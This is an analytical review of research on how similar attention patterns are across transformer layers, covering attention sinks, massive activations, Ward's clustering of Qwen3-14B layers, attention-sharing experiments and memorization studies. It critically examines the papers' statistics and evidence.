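The paper's results support a weaker claim. The 2024 version reports that PIQA produced more redundant attention than GSM8K, a finding the 2026 version leaves out. So the same pairs of layers may be the most similar on both tests, but how similar the layers are overall depends on the text. The two examples are also only two of the 496 pairs in the table. A correlation between the full tables for the two tasks would have been a stronger test.

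The appendix of the 2026 version lists the five tokens that receive the most attention in every layer of LLaMA3-8B, for one PIQA question, one GSM8K problem and a story that the model generated. From layer 2 upwards, the top token is almost always the first one in the text. This attention sink may be one reason why the layers look so similar. Its share of the attention varies with the text:

| Layer | Story after 5 tokens | Story after about 1,000 tokens | PIQA question (37 tokens) | GSM8K problem (702 tokens) |
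|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 13 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

On the mathematics problem, the share drops from 0.57 to 0.30 between layers 7 and 8, which implies a divergence of at least 0.038 between the two layers. On the PIQA question, the share hardly changes, and the corresponding minimum is below 0.001. A researcher looking only at the mathematics problem might therefore place a stage boundary after layer 7, but the PIQA question gives little reason to. Text length can't fully explain the difference, because the long story has more tokens than the mathematics problem but shows only a small drop. However, these are single texts, and averages over 100 samples could look different.

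The first token does not account for all of the similarity. When Mu and colleagues left it out on PIQA and recomputed the weights over the remaining tokens, neighbouring layers in LLaMA3-8B still differed by only about 0.05. However, *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports that attention sinks make different texts look alike when the attention of all layers is combined into a single map. A pattern that appears across datasets could therefore partly reflect a sink present in both.

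*Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models* compares layers and heads on three other datasets: English-to-French translations, common-sense questions, and sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. The similarity maps look broadly consistent across the three. The most similar layers reach a cosine similarity of about 0.90, and several pairs of heads reach nearly 0.99. But the most similar pairs vary in larger models, especially pairs of individual heads.

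The same study offers better evidence that some of the similarity comes from the model rather than the texts. The researchers ranked pairs of heads in LLaMA2-7B twice, first by how similar their attention was on 100 texts, then by how similar their trained query and key weights were. These weights are the same for every text. The top pairs in the two rankings were identical for the translations and the pronoun sentences, and 91 per cent of them matched for the common-sense questions.

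Two heads with similar trained weights compute similar scores from the same input, though heads with dissimilar weights may also do so because of the rotations described above. The result covers only the most similar pairs of heads, so it does not show that any boundary between layers is independent of the text.

### Replacing the attention of individual layers

Two layers with nearly the same attention might be able to use each other's attention weights. To test how much the exact weights matter, Mu and colleagues replaced them in two neighbouring layers of LLaMA3-8B at a time. In one version they used the weights from an earlier layer, with the heads in their original order. In the other they gave every token equal weight.

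Copying attention weights could make the model's performance collapse in the lower layers, but even equal weights did little harm in the higher ones. The 2024 version suggests that this is because the values in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, so a higher layer changes them less in proportion. When copied weights do little harm, that is therefore poor evidence that the layer's own attention resembles the copy, since equal weights also did little harm in the higher layers and are very different from a pattern that puts 60 per cent or more on the first token.

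The results also depended on the task. To keep 90 per cent of its original score, the model needed its own attention in only the lowest layers for PIQA, in the first half of the stack for MMLU, and in most layers for GSM8K. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks. It weakens their practical conclusion that one can reuse attention in the same layers regardless of the task. It is still consistent with their claim that the same layers are similar on every task, because small differences between those layers can matter more on some tasks than on others.

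The 90 per cent rule exaggerates the effect of difficulty. Guessing on PIQA scores 50 per cent, so a fall from 80.7 to 72.6 per cent, the most the rule allows, removes about 26 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing. The limit is only 16 per cent of that advantage on MMLU and 10 per cent on GSM8K, where guessing scores almost nothing. GSM8K also requires the model to write out many steps, and an error in any one can make the final answer wrong.

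Liao and Vargas let four consecutive layers share one set of attention weights, without retraining. In LLaMA3-8B, sharing across layers 27 to 30 reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 51.6 to 45.3 per cent, while sharing across layers 15 to 18 reduced it to 1.4 per cent. Their classification puts all eight layers in the same group, so being in the same group did not predict whether layers could share attention. In LLaMA2-7B, sharing across layers 3 to 6 made the model much worse at predicting the next token, even though these layers had seemed very similar. Some of the damage may come from mismatched heads, since the method keeps the heads in their original order.

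Deshmukh and colleagues likewise found that sharing complete attention weights reduced accuracy, so their method reuses only an earlier layer's choice of important tokens. LISA instead trains the layers to adapt the weights they receive. With LISA in 27 of its 32 layers, LLaMA3-8B kept an average of 88 per cent of its original performance across 12 tests, compared with 47 per cent when the weights were copied unchanged in only 17 layers.

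### Choosing the boundary by the largest gap

Rajabzadeh and colleagues used a similarity cutoff to decide which layers should keep their own attention. They ran 512-token film reviews from IMDB through each model and computed the cosine similarity between the attention of every pair of layers. They then averaged each layer's similarity to all the others, sorted the averages, and put the cutoff at the largest gap. Layers below the cutoff keep their own attention if they are at the beginning or end of the stack.

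Suppose layers 0 to 5 have averages of 0.40, 0.55, 0.84, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.62. When these are sorted, the largest gap is between 0.62 and 0.84, so layers 0, 1 and 5 keep their own attention and layers 2 to 4 can share.

This rule finds unusual layers, but it can miss stages. Suppose eight layers form two blocks, layers 0 to 3 and layers 4 to 7, with a similarity of 0.9 within each block and 0.3 between them. Every layer then has the same average, 0.56, so there is no gap. Conversely, if the averages differ even slightly, one gap will be the largest, whether or not there is a meaningful boundary. The rule suits the researchers' purpose of protecting unusual layers at the two ends, but it cannot show that the middle of the stack forms a single stage.

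They tested the cost of sharing on TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers. Some versions received only further training on ordinary text. Others first went through distillation, in which the modified model learns to reproduce the original's outputs and some of its internal vectors. The averages below cover five language tests:

| Layers sharing attention | Score after further training | Score after distillation and further training | Tokens per second |
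|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | – | 28.4 |
| 23% | 39.3 | 39.3 | 31.0 |
| 41% | 38.0 | 39.2 | 32.6 |
| 77% | 34.8 | 36.2 | 40.5 |

Rajabzadeh and colleagues report a better result, in which the distilled versions with 23 and 41 per cent sharing outperform the original model. Their average includes a sixth test, the English part of XNLI, which measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Scores on XNLI rose from 41.5 to about 53, enough to outweigh the losses elsewhere. Without XNLI, every version with shared attention averages less than the original model's 39.9. The researchers also trained the original model further without any sharing but did not report its XNLI score afterwards, so the improvement on XNLI could come from the training rather than from shared attention.

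At 23 per cent sharing, the loss is small enough to be noise. The sharing involves layers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 in the paper's numbering, all in the lower part of the stack, where Mu and colleagues found that copying attention does the most damage. But TinyLlama could adapt during training, while Mu and colleagues copied attention in a model that was already trained.

Mu and colleagues also trained a 12-layer model from scratch with shared attention in eight layers. It scored about the same as an ordinary model of that size, but both scored near chance on several tests, where sharing attention could not have lowered accuracy much.

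## Four groups of layers in Qwen3-14B

In May 2026, Sorokoletova and colleagues applied Ward's method to the attention patterns of Qwen3-14B and divided its 40 layers into four groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 4, layers 5 and 6, and layers 7 to 39. The researchers who compared Llama and Gemma models had looked for groups by eye or used a simple cutoff. Sorokoletova and colleagues wanted the groups so they could condense the attention of 40 layers into a few numbers per text.

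They found the same groups for verse and prose and concluded that the groups reflect the model's architecture. Their results are fairly good evidence that the lowest seven layers differ from the rest. The exact boundaries within those seven layers are much less certain, and the results give almost no reason to single out the architecture as the cause.

### From 40 prompts to one matrix

The researchers used 20 pairs of prompts, each expressing the same request once in verse and once in prose. The prompts come from a study of requests that models should refuse, so they cover a narrow set of topics. For each prompt, Qwen3-14B generated 50 tokens without first writing out its reasoning. The researchers recorded the attention weight that every head gave to every prompt token at each step.

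With 40 layers of 40 heads, this produces 80,000 sets of attention weights per prompt. To get one profile per layer, the researchers took the maximum over the layer's heads and accumulated the results over the generated tokens. For layer l and prompt token j, the profile is essentially

Pₗ(j) = Σₜ maxₕ Aₗₕ(t, j)

where Aₗₕ(t, j) is the weight that head h assigns to token j while the model generates token t. Dividing the sum by 50 would not affect the later steps, because Pearson correlation ignores scale.

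For each of the 780 pairs of layers, the researchers correlated the two layers' profiles and averaged the correlations over the prompts. Averaging the profiles would not have worked, because prompts of different lengths have profiles of different lengths. The researchers then converted the averages into distances, clustered the layers with Ward's method, and settled on four groups after inspecting the matrix and the tree.

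### One large group and three small ones

Three of the groups together cover seven layers, and the fourth covers the other 33. This resembles the earlier results for Llama and Gemma models, where a few of the lowest layers also differed from a long stretch above them. Two of the Llama studies also found that the last layer was unlike the rest, but the last layer of Qwen3-14B, layer 39, falls into the large group.

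The uneven group sizes count in favour of the result, because Ward's method tends to produce groups of similar size. When it compares possible mergers, it multiplies the squared distance between two groups' centres by nᵤnᵥ/(nᵤ + nᵥ), which grows with the group sizes nᵤ and nᵥ. This factor is 8.2 for joining 16 layers with 17, but only 1.3 for joining layers 1 to 4 with layers 5 and 6. Even so, the algorithm combined all of layers 7 to 39 before it joined those two small groups.

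If the last merger within the large group joined 16 layers with 17, and the distances were Euclidean, the centres of the two small groups must be at least 2.5 times as far apart as the centres of the large group's two halves. So the lower layers probably change more from one layer to the next than the higher ones do.

All four groups are also unbroken runs of layers, although Ward's method ignores the order of the layers. Randomly assigning 40 layers to groups of 1, 2, 4 and 33 would produce four unbroken runs about once in 80 million tries. This rules out pure noise, but a stack in which similarity fades evenly with the distance between layers would also yield unbroken runs.

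Sorokoletova and colleagues report no index of cluster quality, such as the silhouette, which could have shown whether four groups fit better than two or three. They also did no resampling. One could repeatedly draw 20 prompt pairs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recompute the matrix and the tree each time. A boundary that appeared in nearly every tree would not depend on a few unusual prompts. The two versions of a prompt should be drawn together because they share a meaning and so are not independent.

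*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presents a test of whether groups are more distinct than those found in data without real groups, which resampling would not show. The test starts at the top of the tree and fits a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the items below a fork. It then draws artificial datasets from this distribution, clusters them with the same algorithm, and counts how often they split at least as cleanly as the real data. The paper's worked example uses 1,000 such datasets.

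A tree has many forks, so the test uses a stricter threshold for smaller branches. For a branch with Nⱼ of the N items, the threshold is

αⱼ = α × (Nⱼ − 1)/(N − 1)

With 40 layers and an overall error rate of 5 per cent, a branch of seven layers would need a p-value below 0.008. In their simulations, Kimes and colleagues tested only branches with at least ten items. If layers 0 to 6 form one branch of the Qwen3-14B tree, that branch is too small to test the boundaries within it this way.

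Another drawback of the test is that it compares the data with independent draws from one distribution. Layers aren't independent, because each one works on the residual stream it receives from the layer below. The test might therefore report groups even in a stack where the similarity between layers only fades evenly with distance. A better comparison would be to generate artificial stacks with this even fading and count how often they show a boundary as sharp as the one after layer 6.

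### The distance formula and the first token

Sorokoletova and colleagues do not state how they converted correlations into distances. In the earlier four-layer example, switching between 1 − r and √(2(1 − r)) moved a boundary. Kimes and colleagues list a third common option, 1 − |r|, which treats profiles with a strong negative correlation as close.

Using 1 − r as the distance may have contributed to the uneven group sizes. Since 1 − r is half of a squared Euclidean distance, doubling the Euclidean distance between two layers quadruples 1 − r. If the software is designed for unsquared distances, this exaggerates how far unusual layers are from the rest and makes the algorithm more likely to leave them in small groups of their own. This could be part of the reason layer 0 is in a separate group.

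A suitable distance was available even though the correlations were averages. It is √(2(1 − r̄)), where r̄ is the average correlation between two layers, and it equals the straight-line distance between two vectors, one for each layer. To build a layer's vector, one subtracts the mean from each of its 40 profiles, scales each profile to length 1, joins them end to end and divides the result by √40. The dot product of two such vectors is exactly r̄. Clustering the same matrix again with this distance would show whether the four groups depend on the choice of distance formula.

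The paper also does not state whether the profiles include the first token, which often acts as an attention sink. This matters more when the maximum is taken over heads, because a single head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token gives that token a pooled weight near 1.

Suppose a prompt has 41 tokens, and two layers each give the first one a pooled weight of 0.9. Each layer gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 20 other tokens and 0 to the remaining 20. The two sets of 20 have ten tokens in common, as expected by chance. The correlation between the layers' weights is 0 when the first token is excluded and 0.88 when it is included.

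The layers in the large group could therefore share a sink and otherwise attend to different tokens. The position of the boundary makes this plausible, since *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main sink in Qwen3-14B emerges at layer 6. A simple test would be to recompute the correlations without the first token.

### Verse, prose and the architecture

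Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the groups to the architecture because the groups stayed the same between prose and verse, which differ in line breaks, word order and vocabulary. They reason that if the groups came from the text, the groups should change when the text does.

Pairing the prompts was a good way to test for an effect of style, because both versions have the same meaning, so a difference between the groups could not have come from the subject. The comparison is reasonable evidence that this change of style does not move the boundaries, at least for these prompts.

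Many other properties of the input stayed constant. The researchers did not try a second language or another kind of task, such as arithmetic or translation. All the prompts were short requests, probably wrapped in the same chat-format markers. These markers might help keep the groups stable, as Bian and colleagues suggested for BERT.

The researchers used only one trained model and no untrained network with the same design, so the groups could still come from the trained weights even if they were the same for every possible text.

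The architecture of Qwen3-14B is unlikely to explain the four groups on its own. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists the same components for every layer, including eight sets of keys and values that the layer's heads share, so the design does not distinguish layer 5 from layer 4, or layer 7 from layer 6.

The architecture might still explain why layer 0 is different, since it's the only layer whose input hasn't been through an attention step. It might also explain a gradual change with depth, because every layer adds to the residual stream. A sharp boundary after layer 6 is harder to explain without the trained weights, although the architecture may make one more likely to develop during training.

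Perhaps the researchers use "architecture" loosely to mean everything about the model that stays fixed when the prompt changes. In that sense, their claim is reasonable for the two styles they tested.

### How groups can stay the same while attention changes

The same study shows that Qwen3-14B's attention differs clearly between verse and prose. The researchers used the four groups to describe the attention on another 1,200 prompts in verse and 1,197 in prose. They divided the generated text into three phases and the prompt tokens into six kinds, including punctuation, function words (such as articles and prepositions) and figurative language. They then averaged the attention for every combination of phase, layer group and kind of token, which gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers per prompt.

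They then trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 72 numbers by a fixed weight and adds the results, to tell verse from prose. It classified 98.5 per cent of the test prompts correctly using only 39 of the numbers, compared with about half for guessing. The researchers kept both versions of each prompt together in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising the subject.

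This doesn't contradict the finding that the groups stayed the same. The correlations compare two layers on the same text, while the classifier compares different texts. If a change of style affects two layers in the same way, they remain as similar as before. The table gives made-up weights for a text with only three tokens:

| Layer and style | Comma | Article | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A, prose | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
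| Layer B, prose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Layer A, verse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Layer B, verse | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the two layers is 0.997 in both prose and verse, so a clustering algorithm would group them together in either style. But the correlation between layer A's prose and verse profiles is −0.97, and a classifier could easily tell the styles apart.

The classifier's accuracy doesn't confirm that the groups are the right ones, because features built from equal quarters of the stack might have worked just as well. It also doesn't prove that the model processes verse in a special way, because the two styles differ in ways that alter attention directly. For example, the researchers counted line breaks as punctuation, and verse has many of them. If punctuation receives a total weight of 0.3, the average is 0.06 per mark in a text with five marks and 0.02 in a text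 with 15. That might be why higher attention to punctuation, which had the largest multipliers, made the classifier favour prose.

Sorokoletova and colleagues found the strongest signals of style in layers 1 to 6, early in the generated text. For example, attention to figurative language in layers 5 and 6 indicated verse. They call layers 1 to 6 "transition layers" and suggest that the model determines the style there.

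The unequal group sizes could explain part of this result. Suppose one layer gives punctuation 0.10 more weight in prose than in verse, and the other layers show no difference. The group average then differs by 0.05 if that layer is in the pair 5 and 6, but by only 0.003 if it is in the large group of 33 layers. Individual higher layers could therefore have equally strong signals that barely affect the average.

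The researchers trained a second version of the classifier on the unscaled numbers and judged the strength of each signal by the size of its multiplier. They consider these multipliers directly comparable because all the numbers are on the same attention scale. But the effect of a number also depends on how much it varies. A multiplier of 10 on a number that typically varies by 0.01 shifts the classifier's score by 0.1, while a multiplier of 2 on one that varies by 0.1 shifts it by 0.2. This makes the ranking of the layers uncertain, but it does not cast doubt on the classifier's high accuracy.

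### Studies of memorized text

Sorokoletova and colleagues also cite earlier studies that located memorization, the word-for-word repetition of passages from the training data, in particular layers. These studies suggest that different layers can play different roles, but they did not group layers by similarity.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. They counted a 64-token passage as memorized if the model, given the first half, produced the second half exactly. They then trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages from the model's attention weights alone. Three categories worked best: passages the model had not memorized, memorized passages it could largely guess from the first half (for example, because they contain repetitions), and the remaining memorized passages, which they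 called recalled.

Next, they traced which attention weights had led the networks to each category. In the largest Pythia model, which has 36 layers, the evidence for guessing peaked at layer 6, counting from 1. The evidence for recall was strongest in the last six layers, and the middle layers mattered most for passages the model had not memorized.

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, instead altered six Pythia and GPT-Neo models, one layer at a time. They made every token in the layer attend only to itself, so that the layer's attention could not move information between tokens. In the last quarter of the smaller GPT-Neo's layers, this greatly reduced memorization and hardly affected scores on general language tests. In the lower layers, it usually made the model break down. The effect on memorization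 was weaker in larger models.

Part of the contrast may come from the strictness of the memorization test, which required the GPT-Neo models to reproduce 50 tokens exactly. A model that still got each token right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 36 per cent of the time. However, Menta and colleagues also measured the share of matching tokens, which is less strict, and it fell too.

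In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) pointed to the lower layers instead. They measured how strongly the predictions of the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 12 layers, depended on each weight. One head in layer 1, which attends mostly to rare tokens, stood out. Adjusting the 0.1 per cent of weights with the strongest influence made the model forget memorized paragraphs, but adjusting a random 0.1 per cent did not. Stoehr and colleagues still describe memorization as spread across many layers.

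Dentan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of text. They found that 54 per cent of the memorized paragraphs in the GPT-Neo study were computer code, which is easier to guess because its syntax is strict, and guessing depends more on the lower layers.

None of this supports the particular boundaries in Qwen3-14B. The models are different, and a layer can matter for memorization whether or not its attention resembles that of its neighbours. The Pythia results even suggest caution about the large group, layers 7 to 39, which corresponds by relative depth to roughly layers 6 to 35 of the largest Pythia model. That range includes the middle layers, which mattered most for ordinary text, and the last six, which mattered most for recall.

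## How attention to the first token produces a boundary between layers

In Qwen3-14B, the main attention sink emerges at layer 6, and the largest of the four groups of layers begins at layer 7. The two may be connected, because layers that share a sink have similar attention patterns, so a clustering algorithm is likely to draw a boundary where the sink begins.

### From one large vector to a sink

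Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the process in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family. In the lowest layers, the first token's vector is about as long as any other token's. The feed-forward step of a single layer then increases some of that vector's values several hundredfold, and later layers hardly change them. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the middle layers typically add amounts to the affected entries that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations already there.

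The same study explains how one feed-forward step can have such a large effect. In Llama-2-7B, an affected entry k of the output is approximately

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here h is the token's normalized vector, s is a direction of length 1, and λₖ is an unusually large number that depends only on the trained weights. Because of the square, doubling the vector's component along s quadruples the output, and a vector at right angles to s produces almost no output. The affected entries all have nearly the same s, so they grow together in nearly fixed proportions.

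Before the next attention step, the model normalizes every token's vector. Leaving aside a learned multiplier for each entry, the formula is

h̃ = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries and ‖h‖ is the vector's length. This removes the enormous size but keeps the proportions. Suppose two texts begin with different words, whose vectors after the amplification are (2000, 3, −5, 2) and (2000, −4, 1, 6). Normalization turns them into (2, 0.003, −0.005, 0.002) and (2, −0.004, 0.001, 0.006). The attention step therefore receives almost the same input for both words.

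The first token's input is nearly constant, so its key in each head is too. If a head's queries usually point towards that key, the first token gets a high score in almost any text, and the head has a sink. Other heads have queries that lie closer to the keys of ordinary tokens, so they have no sink. Wong and colleagues found that sink tokens have unusually short value vectors, so a head attending to the first token adds little to the residual stream.

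Attention comes before the feed-forward step in each layer, so a massive activation that forms in the feed-forward step of layer 6 can affect attention only from layer 7 onwards. Shi and colleagues found a clear sink in the layer after the onset, but also some attention to the first token in the onset layer itself. They attribute this to a direction that the token's vector had already acquired in earlier layers. The attention weights may therefore change less abruptly than the vector's size, which jumps at the onset.

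### Why the first token

Since the first token can attend only to itself, the attention step applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, this moves the token's vector towards the direction s. Which token comes first hardly matters. When the researchers put each item of Qwen3-14B's vocabulary in the first position, 151,824 of 151,936 developed massive activations, but the same items rarely did so further into a text.

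Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, offer a reason the first token stands out even before the amplification. Every later token receives a weighted average of several value vectors, and averaging reduces variance. For example, with equal weights and independent values, an average over ten tokens has a tenth of the variance of a single value. The first token's output involves no averaging, so it varies more from text to text. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward step of layer 1 amplifies this unusual vector, and the sink begins at layer 2.

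They tested the explanation by preventing the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token, and it became a new sink. Amplifying the difference between that token's attention output and the average output also created a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. This is good evidence that the lack of averaging matters, rather than the position itself or the size of the vector alone. Full stops and line breaks sometimes become sinks in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

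### Mixing, compression and refinement

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of three phases based on these massive activations. In the first phase, which covers up to about 20 per cent of the depth, heads spread their attention widely and mix information from many tokens. In the second, called compression, massive activations appear, many heads attend to the first token, and mixing largely stops. This phase lasts from 20 to 85 per cent of the depth. In the last 15 per cent, called refinement, the other tokens' vectors grow to a size similar to the first token's, and many heads attend to the current token or the one before it.

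"Compression" refers to the token vectors. If one arranges them as the rows of a matrix X, the square of its largest singular value, σ₁², is the largest share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along any single direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector x₀ and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let θᵢ be the angle between xᵢ and x₀, and let

α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, with the sum running over all tokens except the first

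The theorem is

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The strongest direction accounts for at least the squared length of the first token's vector, x₀, plus the squared lengths of the other vectors' components along x₀. This is because the direction of x₀ accounts for exactly M + αR, and the strongest direction cannot account for less.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, all with vectors of length 10, and the other 99 are at right angles to the first. The theorem then guarantees the strongest direction only 1 per cent of the total. If the first token's vector grows to length 1,000, the guaranteed share is 99 per cent. The researchers measure compression by the entropy of these shares,

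H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ² / (M + R)

which is low when a few directions dominate. In the example, it can be at most 0.10 after the growth, while the maximum for 100 directions is 4.6 (with natural logarithms).

The other 99 vectors are unchanged in this example, so low entropy doesn't show that the model has compressed its representation of the text. Normalization also rescales every token's vector to about the same length before the next step, so the first token no longer dominates. The theorem correctly describes how one outlier affects a matrix, but it doesn't prove anything about attention.

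To link the vectors to attention, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran about 7,500 GSM8K problems through six models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. For each layer, they recorded the length of the first token's vector, the entropy, and the sink rate, which is the share of heads that give the first token at least 0.3 of their attention on average. They then correlated the changes from one layer to the next. Changes in length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy across models, roughly what one would expect from the theorem. Their correlation with changes in the sink rate one layer later was 0.58. This second result is more informative because the theorem does not imply it, but it leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained.

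An experiment on LLaMA3-8B gives stronger evidence. It removed only what the feed-forward step of layer 0 adds to the first token's vector. The vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and the sink rate, which had been between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to 0. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The massive activation therefore causes the sinks in this model. Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M build up their massive activations over several layers, and removing only one contribution had a partial effect. In some reported exceptions, sinks persisted even though entropy no longer fell.

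Models can learn to form sinks without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares several versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, each trained from scratch. In the standard version, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46.0 per cent of heads had a sink. With an additional normalization at the end of every attention and feed-forward step, the largest activation fell to 520, yet 44.7 per cent of heads had a sink. With a bounded function in place of normalization, the figures were 153 and 61.0 per cent. LLaMA3-8B lost its sinks in the other experiment because its trained weights depended on the massive activation, whereas a model that never had one can find another way to single out the first token.

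### How a sink changes the correlations

Suppose a model has a sink that begins at layer 3, and three of its layers have these attention profiles for a text of five tokens:

| Layer | First token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Layers 3 and 4 largely disagree about the last four tokens. Layer 3 gives most weight to token 2, which gets the least from layer 4. Layers 2 and 3 divide their attention among these four tokens in exactly the same proportions. Pearson correlation gives the opposite impression if one includes the first token:

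| Pair of layers | With the first token | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | −0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.985 | −0.79 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.44 | −0.79 |

Clustering groups layer 3 with layer 4 when the first token is included, but with layer 2 when it is excluded, which moves the boundary from after layer 2 to after layer 3. The attention sink on the first token makes the layers that have it more similar to each other and less similar to the layers below.

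### Which layer is layer 6?

Comparing sinks with stage boundaries requires exact layer numbers, and the studies count layers differently. Shi and colleagues place the onset in Qwen3-4B at layer 7, while Wong and colleagues place it at layer 6. Neither paper states whether its numbering starts at 0 or 1. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* offers a way to check, because it numbers all attention and feed-forward steps in one sequence starting at 1. The even numbers are feed-forward steps, so step 14 belongs to the seventh layer, which is layer 6 counting from 0.

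| Model | Shi and colleagues | Wong and colleagues | Feed-forward step in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* | The same step as a layer, counted from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 6 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 3 | 8 and 10 | 3 and 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 1 | – | – |

The reported onsets for the Qwen3 models agree if Shi and colleagues count layers from 1 and Wong and colleagues count from 0. Two studies then place the onset in Qwen3-14B at layer 6. The same assumption reconciles the onsets for Qwen2.5-7B but leaves a difference of one layer for Qwen2.5-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference is far too large to come from numbering. The two teams may have identified the onset in different ways.

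### Sink onset and stage boundaries in five models

If the sink produces the boundary, the long group of similar layers should begin one layer after the massive activation appears. Testing this requires combining numbers from separate papers, because the studies that locate massive activations do not group layers by their attention patterns. The boundaries in the table come from Sorokoletova and colleagues' clustering of Qwen3-14B and from the earlier comparisons of Llama and Gemma models.

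| Model | Massive activation appears in | Expected start of the long group | Lower layers that differ from the long group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | 0–6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | 0–3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | 0 and 1 (chat version) |
| LLaMA3-8B | Layer 0 or 1 | Layer 1 or 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Gemma-7B | No single layer | Unclear | 0–3 |

The match is exact for Qwen3-14B and LLaMA2-13B and good for LLaMA2-7B, although Liao and Vargas are inconsistent about where LLaMA2-7B's high similarity starts.

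The evidence for LLaMA3-8B is less clear. Removing layer 0's contribution prevented the massive activation, which suggests that the activation forms there and that the sink should begin at layer 1. But in the texts that Mu and colleagues examined, the first token almost always receives the most attention only from layer 2 upwards, which agrees with their boundary. Layer 0 may start a process that layer 1 completes. This would also fit the value of 1 that Wong and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B, a later version, but not the value of 6 from Shi and colleagues.

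Gemma-7B does not allow a proper test. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that all its token vectors are very long from the start, and that the first token's vector comes to dominate because the others shrink. They do not name a layer at which this gap becomes large enough to produce sinks.

The last layers provide a second test, because massive activations usually disappear there. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward step of layer 30 cancels them, so layer 31 should have a different attention pattern. Liao and Vargas did find that layer 31 was unlike the rest. In LLaMA2-13B, the feed-forward step of layer 38 and the attention step of layer 39 cancel them, and Rajabzadeh and colleagues found that layer 39 differed from the others.

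Qwen3-14B cancels its massive activations in the attention step of layer 39, the last layer. The model computes that layer's attention weights before the output that cancels the activations, so the weights should still show the sink. This could explain why layer 39 belongs to the large group in Qwen3-14B, while the last layer stands apart in the two Llama 2 models. In LLaMA3-8B, the cancellation comes in the last feed-forward step, too late to affect any attention weights. Consistent with this, Mu and colleagues did not list the last layer among the unusual ones, but Liao and Vargas separated it in all their models, including LLaMA3-8B.

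Together, the two ends make it fairly likely that the sink contributes to these boundaries, but the evidence is only that their positions coincide in a handful of models. Some matches could be accidental, because sinks and boundaries both tend to occur in the lowest fifth of the stack. Another change in the same layer could also be responsible.

The match also gives little support to a separate refinement phase in Qwen3-14B. That phase should begin at about layer 34 of 40, but the clustering has no boundary there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the other tokens' vectors begin to grow at 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, well before the phase starts. Such a gradual change might not produce a sharp boundary.

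### Boundaries that the sink does not explain

Sink onset accounts for only one of the three boundaries in Qwen3-14B. Layer 0 may stand apart because of its unusual input. The boundary after layer 4 is harder to explain, since no study has found a sink that starts at layer 4 or 5. Some attention to the first token before the onset, as in Qwen3-4B, could make layers 5 and 6 resemble each other, but nobody has measured such early attention in Qwen3-14B. One early sink head among 40 would be enough to affect the profiles that Sorokoletova and colleagues used.

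The massive activation also doesn't explain why layers 10 to 13 of LLaMA3-8B differ from the layers on either side, since it is present throughout the middle layers. However, a sink can weaken without disappearing. Wong and colleagues found that attention to the first token was lowest in the middle layers of a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. LLaMA3-8B showed a similar dip around layer 13 on the mathematics problem described earlier, and this dip could separate a few middle layers from the rest.

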